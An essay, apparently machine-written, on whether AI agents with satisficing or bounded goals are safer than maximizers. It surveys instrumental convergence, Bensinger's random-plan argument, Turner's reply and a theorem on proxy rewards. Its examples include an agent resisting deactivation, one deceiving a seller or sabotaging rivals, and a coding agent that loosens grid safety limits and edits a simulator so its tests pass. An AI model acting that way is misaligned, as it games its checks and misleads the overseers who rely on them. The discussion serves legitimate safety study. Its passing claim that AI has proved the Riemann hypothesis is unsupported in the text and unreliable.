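# Satisficing versus maximizing: whether AI systems with bounded goals are safer than those with unbounded ones

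## What satisficing, maximizing and bounded goals mean

Satisficing means looking through the options until one is good enough, then taking it. Maximizing means taking the option that scores highest. Economists and psychologists have argued since the 1950s over which better describes human choice. In AI safety, the question is how to design AI systems. Many arguments about dangerous AI trace the danger to an agent, a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, searching hard for the best way to achieve something ambitious. By that reasoning, an agent should be safer if it has a goal it can finish or settles for an adequate plan. Whether it is safer depends on what is limited, and people use "bounded" for at least four different limits.

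### Simon's house seller

The idea of satisficing comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he attacked "economic man", the figure in economic theory who knows his options, ranks every outcome and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when choices are at all complex. He proposed that they set an aspiration level, which separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory results, and look for an option whose possible outcomes all lie above it. His example is someone selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable. An offer of 25,000 would be better than one of 16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

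The usual rival is the rule of maximizing expected utility, the average of an option's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities:

$$V = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

Suppose the seller has an offer of 16,000 dollars. If she refuses it, there is an even chance that a second buyer pays 25,000 or that she has to sell for 12,000. If utility is just money, the expected utility of waiting is 0.5 × 25,000 + 0.5 × 12,000 = 18,500 dollars, so a maximizer refuses the offer. Simon's seller accepts it, because 16,000 is above her minimum acceptable price and one of the possible outcomes of waiting is below it.

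Writers on AI safety usually define a satisficer slightly differently, as an agent that accepts any plan whose *expected* score passes the threshold. Waiting has an expected value of 18,500, so it passes too, and the rule doesn't favor the safe sale over the gamble.

The maximizer is nonetheless the standard model of a capable agent, partly because of a 1944 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, the theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet three consistency conditions (ordering, continuity and independence) chooses as if maximizing a sum like the one above. Some theorists go further and expect strong optimization to turn any agent into a maximizer. The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses the model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) but doubts this second argument for it.

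Simon's motive was to reduce the computation needed to make a decision. In one chess position he tried, there were about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, but by looking only for clearly won positions he had to examine fewer than 100. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) again recommended satisficing models for reaching good enough decisions with a reasonable amount of computation. A person stops at "good enough" because searching further takes too much effort. The AI safety proposal differs in that the machine would stop there even though it could easily continue.

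Philosophers disagree about whether satisficing is rational. Michael Slote defended it in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), partly by arguing that a person bent on getting the most good out of every situation suffers anxieties that a more casual person avoids. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, replied that this is a reason not to optimize each small choice, but no reason against optimizing one's life as a whole. Someone who wants the best life will often buy the first adequate toothpaste. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed six decades of research and found that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the options and probabilities are known, but can do better when they are not. Schmidtz's point is the more worrying one for AI, because a system that satisfices on small matters can still maximize on large ones.

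### Four kinds of bound

Imagine a software agent that sells the house on the owner's behalf. Its designers could limit it in several ways.

A goal can have a ceiling. For example, an agent might score 1 for any sale above 15,000 dollars and 0 for anything else, so a higher price adds nothing. But the agent may still be a maximizer, in which case it will keep raising the probability of a sale, from 99 percent to 99.9 percent and higher, perhaps by sabotaging rival listings. A ceiling also doesn't make a goal modest. Tarsney notes that when the number of possible outcomes is finite, every utility function has an upper limit and can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The goal's ambition matters more, meaning how hard the goal is to achieve in the world, and so how few of the possible plans achieve it. Curing cancer, for example, is a goal an agent could finish, but it is extremely ambitious.

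They could instead put a threshold in the rule for choosing plans, so that the agent accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of a sale. Unlike the maximizer, this agent is allowed to stop once it finds such a plan. But the rule also allows a plan that uses sabotage to reach a 99.999 percent chance.

A limit on search or capability restricts what the agent can find or do but doesn't change its goal. For example, the agent might compare only ten plans, or be able only to send emails. Simon's "bounded rationality" describes limits of this kind. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and proposes calling an agent's behavior correct if its decisions are reasonable given its information, time and resources. An agent could meet this standard of competence while pursuing something awful. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*,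 Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that constraining an AI's capability by the right amount both averts catastrophe and leaves the AI useful. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better end of a trusted range of behavior, limit the search statistically. The weakness of all these limits is that developers are trying to make agents more capable, while the underlying goal stays the same.

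Finally, the designers could limit the time or scope of the task, for example by telling the agent to sell one particular house by Friday. The agent then gains nothing from other houses or from next year's market. It can still do drastic things before Friday, and their effects will last past the deadline.

Much of the dispute over bounded goals comes from treating evidence about one of these bounds as evidence about another. Schmidtz noticed this confusion about human goals. Someone who will be content once he is a millionaire by thirty is a satisficer, even if his target is extremely high, and someone with simple tastes may still optimize energetically.

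Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a current proposal, shows how much the difference can matter. Training can give an AI wants its developers never intended, and some of these take very little to satisfy. If a model wants high marks from its grader, the developers can give it top marks after every task, provided they do not catch it undermining their control. In the idealized version of the proposal, such an AI has no reason to attempt a takeover unless it rates its chance of success above about 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep giving it top marks. If it is 90 percent confident of that, the threshold is about 89 percent.

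This ceiling gives an AI little reason to gamble when it already has nearly everything it wants. Redwood Research acknowledges two limits to this protection. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity could have good enough odds to gamble anyway. And if a tenth of a model's motivation is ambitious and misaligned, satisfying the other nine tenths may leave the ambitious part to determine its behavior.

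### Proxies and Goodhart's law

So far the house seller's goal has been exactly what the owner wants. Designers of AI systems can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they train a system on a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what they care about. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a content recommender that is meant to benefit its users but is scored on how long they spend on the platform. Content that leaves people angry, misinformed or addicted scores well because it holds their attention.

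The more strongly a process selects for a proxy, the more the gap between the proxy and the goal matters. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with a basketball team chosen by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so this method works better than choosing at random, but the tallest players will on average be worse than their height suggests, because some of what makes them tall is unrelated to basketball ability.

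In one of their toy examples, true quality varies across options with a variance of 1, and the measured score is true quality plus or minus 10, decided by a coin toss. Picking the options with the highest scores then selects almost entirely for lucky tosses.

That failure is fairly mild, since the choice is only disappointing. Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse one, in which strong selection on a proxy leads to cases outside the observed range, where the proxy is no longer linked to the goal. Weak optimization may not reveal this problem, so it can appear with little warning.

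The best theoretical argument for modesty is that if a proxy is a fair guide among ordinary options and a bad one among extreme options, an agent that stays among the ordinary ones should do tolerably well even with a flawed objective. This argument supports limits on optimization pressure, and only indirectly supports ceilings on the score. If the recommender's score is capped at one hour of viewing per day, a second hour adds nothing to it, but the angriest videos may still be the surest way to fill the first.

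### Instrumental convergence

The other main reason to fear strong optimizers is instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few things, such as survival and resources, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. The stock example, which Tarsney takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a machine sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Fetching a cup of coffee is a very bounded goal, but it still gives the machine a reason to stay on. Bounded goals may make an agent safer in other ways, but they don't remove that reason.

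An agent with a bounded goal may have less use for power, or use for a different kind. Tarsney distinguishes agents that are "easy to please", who find most outcomes nearly ideal, from agents that are "hard to please", who find most of them nearly worthless. His formal example, applied here to ten possible outcomes, shows how the two can want different kinds of power. The agent can either rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes does best to rule out the bad one, since boosting a good one would leave a 1/12 chance of the bad one. An agent that values only one outcome does best to boost it, which gives it a probability of 1/4 instead of the 1/9 it would have if the agent ruled out another outcome.

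Near-absolute power would help both, and Tarsney concludes that most maximizers would have reason to seek it unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very serious drawbacks. Both exceptions are more likely to apply to agents with modest goals, which usually have good prospects already.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) objects that showing power is useful does not show that agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a good objection to any inference from "useful" to "catastrophic", but it depends on the agent having other values to weigh against the gain, and the coffee machine in the thought experiment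 has none. Whether real systems are more like Thorstad or the coffee machine, and to what extent, is an empirical question.

The evidence so far is suggestive at best. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, cites experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation in adversarial test settings, and attributes the behavior to goal pursuit rather than a survival instinct. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of models trained on tasks with checkable answers, treats the instrumental convergence thesis as conditional, since such behavior may be useful only for some combinations of capability and goal-directedness. It also warns that a model can write out reasoning about evading shutdown without having any corresponding goal.

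### Three claims

Three claims run through the debate over bounded goals, and people who accept one often assume the others.

The boldest claim is that danger comes from optimization, not randomness. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of it, in which random or simple behavior is safe and catastrophe requires extraordinary competence. The claim has to be limited to catastrophe because ordinary accidents require no competence. Levine imagines a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address.

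Another claim is that a modest goal limits the danger, because many ordinary plans achieve an easy goal, so an agent has no need to search among strange ones and little to gain from power. This seems doubtful for a maximizer, which can nearly always find a way to make success slightly more likely. It seems more plausible for an agent that stops when the result is good enough, if anyone can build one that stays that way.

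The remaining claim is that modest plans can still do serious harm through their side effects. A side effect is a change to the world that the goal neither requires nor penalizes. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to free some space on one disk within the hour, and the agent deletes the only copy of the patient records. The harm occurs even though the goal has an upper limit, the first adequate plan is enough, the search takes little effort and the task ends within minutes.

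## A plan drawn at random from those that achieve a hard goal

An AI can do serious harm without an ambitious goal, for example by deleting the only copy of a hospital's records. A well-known argument about extremely ambitious goals holds that if a goal is hard enough, nearly every plan that achieves it would be catastrophic, whoever or whatever came up with the plan. If so, an AI that settles for the first adequate plan is hardly safer than one that insists on the best, because nearly all the adequate plans are catastrophic too.

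### Bensinger's thought experiment

Rob Bensinger set out the argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. He imagines picking a plan, meaning a sequence of actions, at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. Almost all of these plans would accomplish nothing, so he considers only those that would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human ability. His example is fast whole-brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of an entire human brain at high speed. If someone pressed a button to execute a plan picked this way, knowing nothing else about it, Bensinger expects that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

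Bensinger argues that emulating a brain is so hard that it usually requires gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. He also applies instrumental convergence to the plans themselves, since a plan is more likely to work if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. Such steps are bad for humans, whose bodies, food, water and air are all resources, and who might interfere by building a rival AI.

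Bensinger thinks the danger is "in the task itself", and that it is a misconception to attribute it to something murky about "agents" or self-awareness. He thinks some plans for emulating a brain are safe, but the vast majority are not. He suggests that people find this hard to believe because the impressive plans they know about came from other people, who share most of their values and ways of thinking.

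An earlier version of the argument appears in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He imagines a list of all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the workable plans involve acquiring resources in ways that are bad for people, because "acquire resources" takes far less information to specify than human values do. An AI that only writes plans and never acts would have the same problem. Its users would have to read an enormous number of plans to find one that works and isn't hostile to human values, though they might ask for 100 and expect half of them to be reasonable.

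### Random actions and random outcomes

A plan chosen at random can be lethal, even though random behavior is supposed to be safe. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the origins of instrumental convergence, explains the difference with the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A player who presses buttons at random soon runs into a ghost and loses. But suppose someone lists every way the game could end, picks one at random, and tells a skilled player to bring it about. Most of the possible endings come after the first level, so the player will nearly always have to play well enough to survive and clear that level, even though the ending was chosen at random.

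Bensinger's plan is like the skilled player's game. He adds only one fact, that the plan succeeds. This rules out all the plans that would have achieved nothing, and the remaining plans are as competent as the goal requires. The thought experiment is therefore compatible with the theorem by Marklund and colleagues in which random behavior is safe.

Bensinger's argument also differs from the usual form of instrumental convergence, as Turner (2026) points out in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. The usual thesis is that most *goals* give an agent reason to seek things like power, while Bensinger's is that most *plans* that achieve a given hard goal are dangerous, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence". Evidence against one need not count against the other. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires,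 and concludes that the odds of its choosing to promote its own survival or acquire resources are no better than even. Critics have replied that his models leave out the relevant actions, such as putting oneself in a better position for later. But even if Gallow is right, his result doesn't count against Bensinger's argument, because a random desire may be easy to satisfy, and Bensinger's argument is about plans that achieve something very hard.

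### A toy calculation

A plan drawn at random from those that achieve a hard goal can be much more likely to be dangerous than one drawn from all possible plans. As an invented example, suppose there are a million possible plans, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Of the million, 10,000 achieve a modest goal, such as tidying a database of brain scans, and 10 of those are dangerous. Only 10 achieve an ambitious goal, such as emulating a brain, and 9 of those are dangerous.

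| Plans to draw from | Number of plans | Dangerous plans | Risk of a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Plans that achieve the modest goal | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Plans that achieve the ambitious goal | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Learning that a plan achieves the modest goal reveals nothing about whether it is dangerous, because 1 percent of the dangerous plans achieve that goal and so do 1 percent of the safe ones. Learning that a plan achieves the ambitious goal changes everything. Of the 1,000 dangerous plans, 9 achieve it, compared with 1 of the 999,000 safe plans, so a dangerous plan is about 9,000 times as likely to succeed. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after learning of the success are the odds before, multiplied by that ratio:

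$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{9/1{,}000}{1/999{,}000} = \frac{1}{999} \times 8{,}991 = 9$$

Odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90 percent.

The ambitious goal is risky only because dangerous plans are assumed to be about 9,000 times as likely as safe ones to achieve it. The rarity of success does not raise the risk by itself. Imagine that the goal is to open a padlock and that only 10 of the million plans contain the right combination. Success is just as rare, but plans with the right combination are no more likely to be dangerous than the others, so the risk stays at 0.1 percent. In the original example, if there were 91 safe ways to emulate a brain instead of one, the risk would fall to 9 percent. Bensinger gives reasons to expect a large difference between dangerous and safe plans for goals like brain emulation, but nobody knows how to count the plans.

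An agent that picks at random among the plans that work is a satisficer, and Turner has a theorem about how such agents tend to seek power. In this model, the agent has a 90 percent chance of picking a dangerous plan when its goal is ambitious and a 0.1 percent chance when its goal is modest. A maximizer with the same modest goal could be far more dangerous. If one of the 10 dangerous plans is slightly more likely to succeed than the 9,990 safe ones, the maximizer will choose it every time. So in this model, satisficing helps a great deal when the goal is modest but hardly at all when it is ambitious.

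### Does the danger lie in the task?

Turner rejects the idea that the danger lies in the task itself. The world determines which plans are possible and how well each would work, but something still has to choose among them. He uses the phrase "AI psychology" for everything that affects this choice, including the AI's goals, its habits and its methods of search. People who place the danger in the task are, he argues, quietly assuming an AI that chooses like this:

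$$f(\text{Plans}) = \arg\max_{p \,\in\, \text{Plans}} \text{SuccessProbability}(p)$$

An AI whose only criterion is success takes whichever plan is most likely to succeed. An AI with a reliable safety constraint would choose from the same plans and accept a lower chance of success. Turner calls the difference the alignment tax. Suppose, for illustration, that the best dangerous plan has a 95 percent chance of success and the best safe plan has an 80 percent chance. The tax is then 15 percentage points. The world determines the size of the tax, but whether an AI accepts the lower chance of success depends on the AI itself.

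Turner considers two extremes. For a task like torturing everyone forever, no safe plan exists, so the danger is in the task itself. If safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from how the AI chooses. Most tasks fall in between. A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 75 percent chance of success may choose a safe plan despite its 15-point lower chance of success, but it doesn't have to.

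Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from those that succeed, so he doesn't assume the maximizing rule in the formula. Turner's objection still applies, because drawing at random while favoring shorter plans is also an assumption about how AI systems choose. An AI that is averse to lying would settle on different plans from an AI that hates people.

One commenter on Turner's essay defended Bensinger with a comparison from physics. An open sliding door connects two equal containers of gas. Anyone who closes it will practically never trap more than 55 percent of the molecules on one side, because very few arrangements of the molecules are that lopsided. A device that tracked every molecule and opened and shut the door accordingly could trap more, so in principle the result depends on how the door operates. But the scarcity of lopsided arrangements still explains why ordinary people fail.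 The claim that "most plans that work kill everyone" might similarly explain why ordinary attempts to build such an AI would end badly.

The commenter left open whether the comparison holds. It works for gas because constant collisions shuffle the molecules without favoring any particular arrangement. In training, however, developers reward some kinds of behavior and discourage others, so the comparison depends on whether that influence still works when an AI is planning something nobody has done before.

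Turner seems right about the logic, but he doesn't claim that powerful AI will be safe. He allows that a weaker conjecture may be true, that training an AI hard for success will by default produce a system that picks dangerous plans, largely because so many of the available plans are dangerous. This is a prediction about how developers will train AI systems, so it needs evidence about training. Thorstad has a similar complaint about the leading defenses of instrumental convergence.

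### The tiger and its teeth

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, uses a short story to illustrate how danger could arise without an agent. Someone has built a text predictor that is brilliant but apparently harmless. It has no wants and no memory, and each time it runs it can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it outputs a short program that would ask copies of the model for ideas, ask for code to carry out each idea, and run all of the code.

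The user reads the program and sensibly doesn't run it. Veedrac imagines what might have happened if the user had. The program might have crashed, or placed a pile of orders. Or some of the copies might have detected their poor coordination and written tools to fix it, until the tangle of programs became a capable agent working only to get paperclips. The original model never had this goal. It produced the program because it was good at answering questions, and a program that pursues the goal is a good answer. Veedrac concludes that being very good at general tasks brings dangerous options within reach, and that an agent merely acts on them.

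This is fiction, and the growth from a few lines of code to a runaway agent is the part that most needs an argument. The first step is realistic enough, because many AI agents today are programs that repeatedly call a language model and run the code it writes.

The story also separates the difficulty of a task from the pursuit of a better answer, which Bensinger's example combines. Bensinger blames the difficulty, but getting paperclips by tomorrow is easy, and the first answer was both adequate and safe. The trouble began when the user asked for something better, so the story supports satisficing for easy tasks like this one.

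### Do trained systems choose plans this way?

Bensinger says in a footnote that a random plan is not a particularly good approximation of what a machine learning system produces, but he thinks a plan from a civilization of people like John von Neumann is an even worse one. He argues that people trust plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human minds, and that neither will be true of plans from powerful AI.

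The preference for short plans is the oddest part of the model. In the standard mathematical version, each extra binary digit halves the chance of drawing a plan, so a plan that is 100 digits longer is about 10<sup>30</sup> times less likely. This could favor safety, since a complete plan for taking over the world may well be longer than a safe plan for the task at hand. But the shortest plan might be to run some compact program and follow its output, and that program might be a powerful AI that nobody understands. When a reader complained that this makes the argument nearly circular, Bensinger answered that it only adds a step between the plan and the disaster. He may be right, but we can infer little about the plans a language model would write from a result about bizarre short programs.

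Developers make such models by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce its errors. In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that Bensinger's length-weighted draw poorly describes this process. Others thought that random sampling describes it better than one might expect. One commenter cited research suggesting that gradient descent favors much the same networks as filling a network with random weights again and again until one set happens to perform well.

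That finding supports Bensinger less than it seems to, because the crude method samples networks rather than plans, and keeps those that do well on training examples rather than those that emulate brains. Pope's answer was that *any* training process can be described as a random draw from some distribution. Anyone arguing for disaster therefore has to show which distribution training produces and how it differs from the one human learning produces. For the toy calculation, that means explaining where the 9 and the 1 come from.

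Another commenter questioned the need to describe the difference exactly, arguing that human plans reflect human biology and culture, and that a machine without either is unlikely to favor the same plans by accident. Pope replied that people's learning biases also differ without making them all enemies, and that training on human data pushes a network toward human-like biases.

Today's language models start out by learning to predict human writing, so asking one what a careful team of engineers would do is very different from drawing at random from all the plans that would work. Bensinger considers this point but argues that most systems that imitate people well would not work like people inside, just as a program can model clouds without being a cloud. That is true, but the danger in his thought experiment comes from the plan, not the mechanism that produces it. If a system reliably outputs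 the plans that decent engineers would write, its alien inner workings don't make those plans any worse.

Imitation has a different problem. Nobody has ever emulated a human brain, so engineers' plans for doing it would mostly fail. A developer who insists on success has to select the rare plans that work, or train the model further by rewarding results. Either method brings back the selection that made Bensinger's draw dangerous, though it would start from a much better set of plans. If only 1 in 10 successful human-like plans were dangerous, the same calculation would give a risk of 10 percent instead of 90. A 10 percent chance of killing everyone is still alarming, but the difference shows how much the risk depends on the base distribution, the ordinary spread of behavior from which the selection starts.

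### Chess, mathematics and the rest of the world

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose debate with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky prompted the cancer conversation, replied to it by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals and asking whether the argument still worked. The goals included beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each goal, but it plainly fails for chess. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, and he asked what makes curing cancer dangerous in the same way.

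Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy for a computer and isolated, while founding a company is hard and involves the world at every step. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is hard but isolated, so the commenter guessed that a safe system could probably prove it.

That guess has held up. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, and there is no sign that the systems involved tried to seize anything. This is striking because writers on AI risk had long used the conjecture as an example of a harmless-looking goal that could lead a machine to seize the world's computers. Few possible texts are proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, and by a simple count of successful texts, the goal is at least as hard as emulating a brain. But like the combination to the padlock,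 a proof is correct or incorrect whatever happens in the world, so resources and allies don't make it any more correct.

So intellectual difficulty differs from difficulty in changing the world, and Bensinger's argument applies to the second. His wording mostly reflects this, since he writes about pushing the world into a state that is hard to reach. The Riemann proof still counts against any version of the argument that treats great intelligence or superhuman results as dangerous by themselves.

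Defenders of the argument reply that a chess program behaves well because its designers described the whole game and gave it only legal moves. A general agent with the same goal could download a stronger chess program, or frighten the grandmaster with a secret about his private life. Even mathematics is isolated only as long as the system works on the proof and not on getting more computers to find it. One commenter added that a system with enough resources and a clear way to solve the problem has no reason to look elsewhere. This may partly explain why the Riemann proof came about so peacefully. It would mean that how ambitious a goal is depends partly on what the developers have already provided.

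Ngo agreed that an arbitrarily powerful optimizer would be dangerous even at chess, but he wanted to know whether the *first* AI able to do a valuable task must be dangerous. People evolved to be good at pursuing goals in the world and are fairly bad at abstract thought, so a machine might overtake them in science while remaining much worse than they are at gaining power. Proving the Riemann hypothesis fits this hope, but that doesn't show how many other valuable tasks do.

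Even if isolated tasks are safe, they may not be the tasks people most want done. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky assumes that developers will keep pushing AI systems to be more autonomous, creative and ambitious. In his example, one team uses AI to build a wildly successful snack company, and a rival pushes its own AI to make more addictive snacks and market them more aggressively. He also compares the chess computer Deep Blue, which can only move pieces, with an assistant that has a web browser and instructions to buy a great television at a great price. The assistant might get a better price by emailing strangers, deceiving a seller or exploiting a security flaw. Buying a television is a modest goal, so most plans that achieve it are harmless, but an agent searching for the best deal can now choose harmful ones too.

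Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that success at long, complicated projects in the world goes together with behaving as if one wants things. Surprises will come up, and the system has to work around each one and get back on course. A system that does this reliably will also tend to work around people who get in its way. Soares admits that chess is a partial exception, since it also takes long-range planning, and describes the distinction as a matter of degree.

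This is a good reason to expect danger from an AI that runs a whole project by itself, but many ambitious projects can be divided. In curing cancer, for example, an AI could predict how molecules will bind to proteins, which is nearly as isolated a task as proving a theorem, while people continue to run clinical trials and build factories, which are not isolated at all. Dividing the work this way is slower and costs more than handing over the entire project, so competing companies will be tempted to stop doing it.

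## A theorem in which random behavior is safe and competence is dangerous

Nobody can count the plans in Bensinger's argument, but Marklund and colleagues address the same worry mathematically. They ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable AI can safely pursue it. In their model, this amount can be prohibitively large. An agent whose objective contains less does worse, on average, by pursuing it very skillfully than by acting at random.

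### The setup

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. A policy is a complete rule for how the agent acts, and an outcome is everything that results. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The true reward, $r^*$, scores every outcome from −1 to 1 according to how much the designer likes it. The designer can't write $r^*$ down in full, so the agent gets a proxy reward, $\hat r$.

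In the model, the agent then learns perfectly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designer, however, has to write the proxy without knowing what the agent will discover.

Both rewards depend only on outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist. Other objectives depend directly on the agent's actions, for example when developers train an AI to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are appealing because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. For the same reason, the designer can't foresee which methods the agent will find.

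### Two kinds of ignorance

To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants.

An *uninformed policy* contains no information about the environment or the true reward. An example is a humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random weights, which will fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The average true reward of the best uninformed policy is called the contemporary value, $V_0$, because it is meant to represent the designer's starting point before deploying any AI.

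The other agent is extremely competent but pursues an *uninformed reward*. The robot is now superintelligent, and a network with random weights scores the images from its cameras. The robot does everything it can to produce high-scoring images, and a world that produces them may look nothing like the present one. Like Turner's skilled Pac-Man player, it is very good at reaching an arbitrary ending. The average true reward in this case is the primordial value, $\bar V$. Marklund and colleagues expect $\bar V$ to be close to zero, far below $V_0$, because they think the vast majority of possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people.

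Catastrophe means an average true reward below a safety threshold, $V^\dagger$, which lies somewhere between these two baselines.

Their more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, people keep running the grid as they do today. If it acts at random, it will probably never write a change that anyone accepts, let alone one that causes a blackout. But suppose it skillfully maximizes a proxy that rewards fewer outages and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. To keep passing the tests, it edits the simulator. The company now sees fewer outages and perfect test results, while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designer can rule out this trick once someone notices it, but Marklund and colleagues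 argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

The safety of random behavior is an assumption of this model, not a result. The threshold can't be higher than $V_0$, so the best uninformed policy is by definition never catastrophic. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that falls over, or for an agent whose code changes need someone's approval, but less so for an agent that already has permission to delete files on a hospital's server.

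### How many bits a safe objective needs

The main theorem depends on how easily an agent can bring about a particular outcome. The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that fully understands the environment could produce it. Averaged over the environments the agent might face, this is $p_{\text{att}}(o)$. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's average true reward is to reach the safety threshold, then

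$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)} \; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, or the number of bits the proxy contains about the true reward. If the designer conveys her preferences in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least this many bits. On the right, $\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, Bern(*p*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent competently pursues an uninformed reward. $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is therefore slightly above the low baseline.

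The remaining symbol, $d_{\text{KL}}$, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For coins that land heads with probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

$$d_{\text{KL}} = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is zero when the coins are identical, and it becomes large when an outcome that is common with the *p* coin is very rare with the *q* coin.

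Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the low baseline is 0.01 and no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. The KL divergence is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by one millionth gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case, adapted from one that Marklund and colleagues analyze, shows why attainability matters so much. Every possible outcome sits in one of a million boxes. The environment will open one box, and the agent can then reach any outcome inside it but none outside. It will take the outcome with the highest proxy score. The designer doesn't know which box will open, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in a large share of the boxes. This takes an average of at least 2.33 bits of information per box. Because the rewards in one box reveal nothing about those in another, the proxy in effect needs separate information for every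 box, or at least 2.33 million bits in total.

Other inputs give very different answers:

| Safety threshold | Low baseline | Highest attainability | Minimum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9.0 million |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 5,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 90% | 2.6 |

The fourth row shows that the information needed depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Ruling out only the very worst performance takes far less than guaranteeing a tolerable average.

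Even 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Collecting that much information by having people compare pairs of answers would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, since each conveys at most one bit. But developers often build a reward model, the network that scores an AI's answers, from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want and fear. The information from that text also counts toward the 2.3 million bits.

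Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. An outcome for the coding agent is a record of all its future prompts, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. That would be prohibitive, but the terabyte estimate seems doubtful. The KL term depends on how many bits are needed to pick out *some* safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, this takes about ten bits, however long the logs are. With a threshold of 0.5, the low baseline would have to be about 1 in 2<sup>16,000</sup> for the KL term to reach even a kilobyte.

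The argument therefore depends mostly on attainability. The attainability of an exact sequence of logs could be far below one in a billion, which would make the bound extremely large, but most of what is in the logs doesn't matter to anyone.

### When outcomes resemble one another

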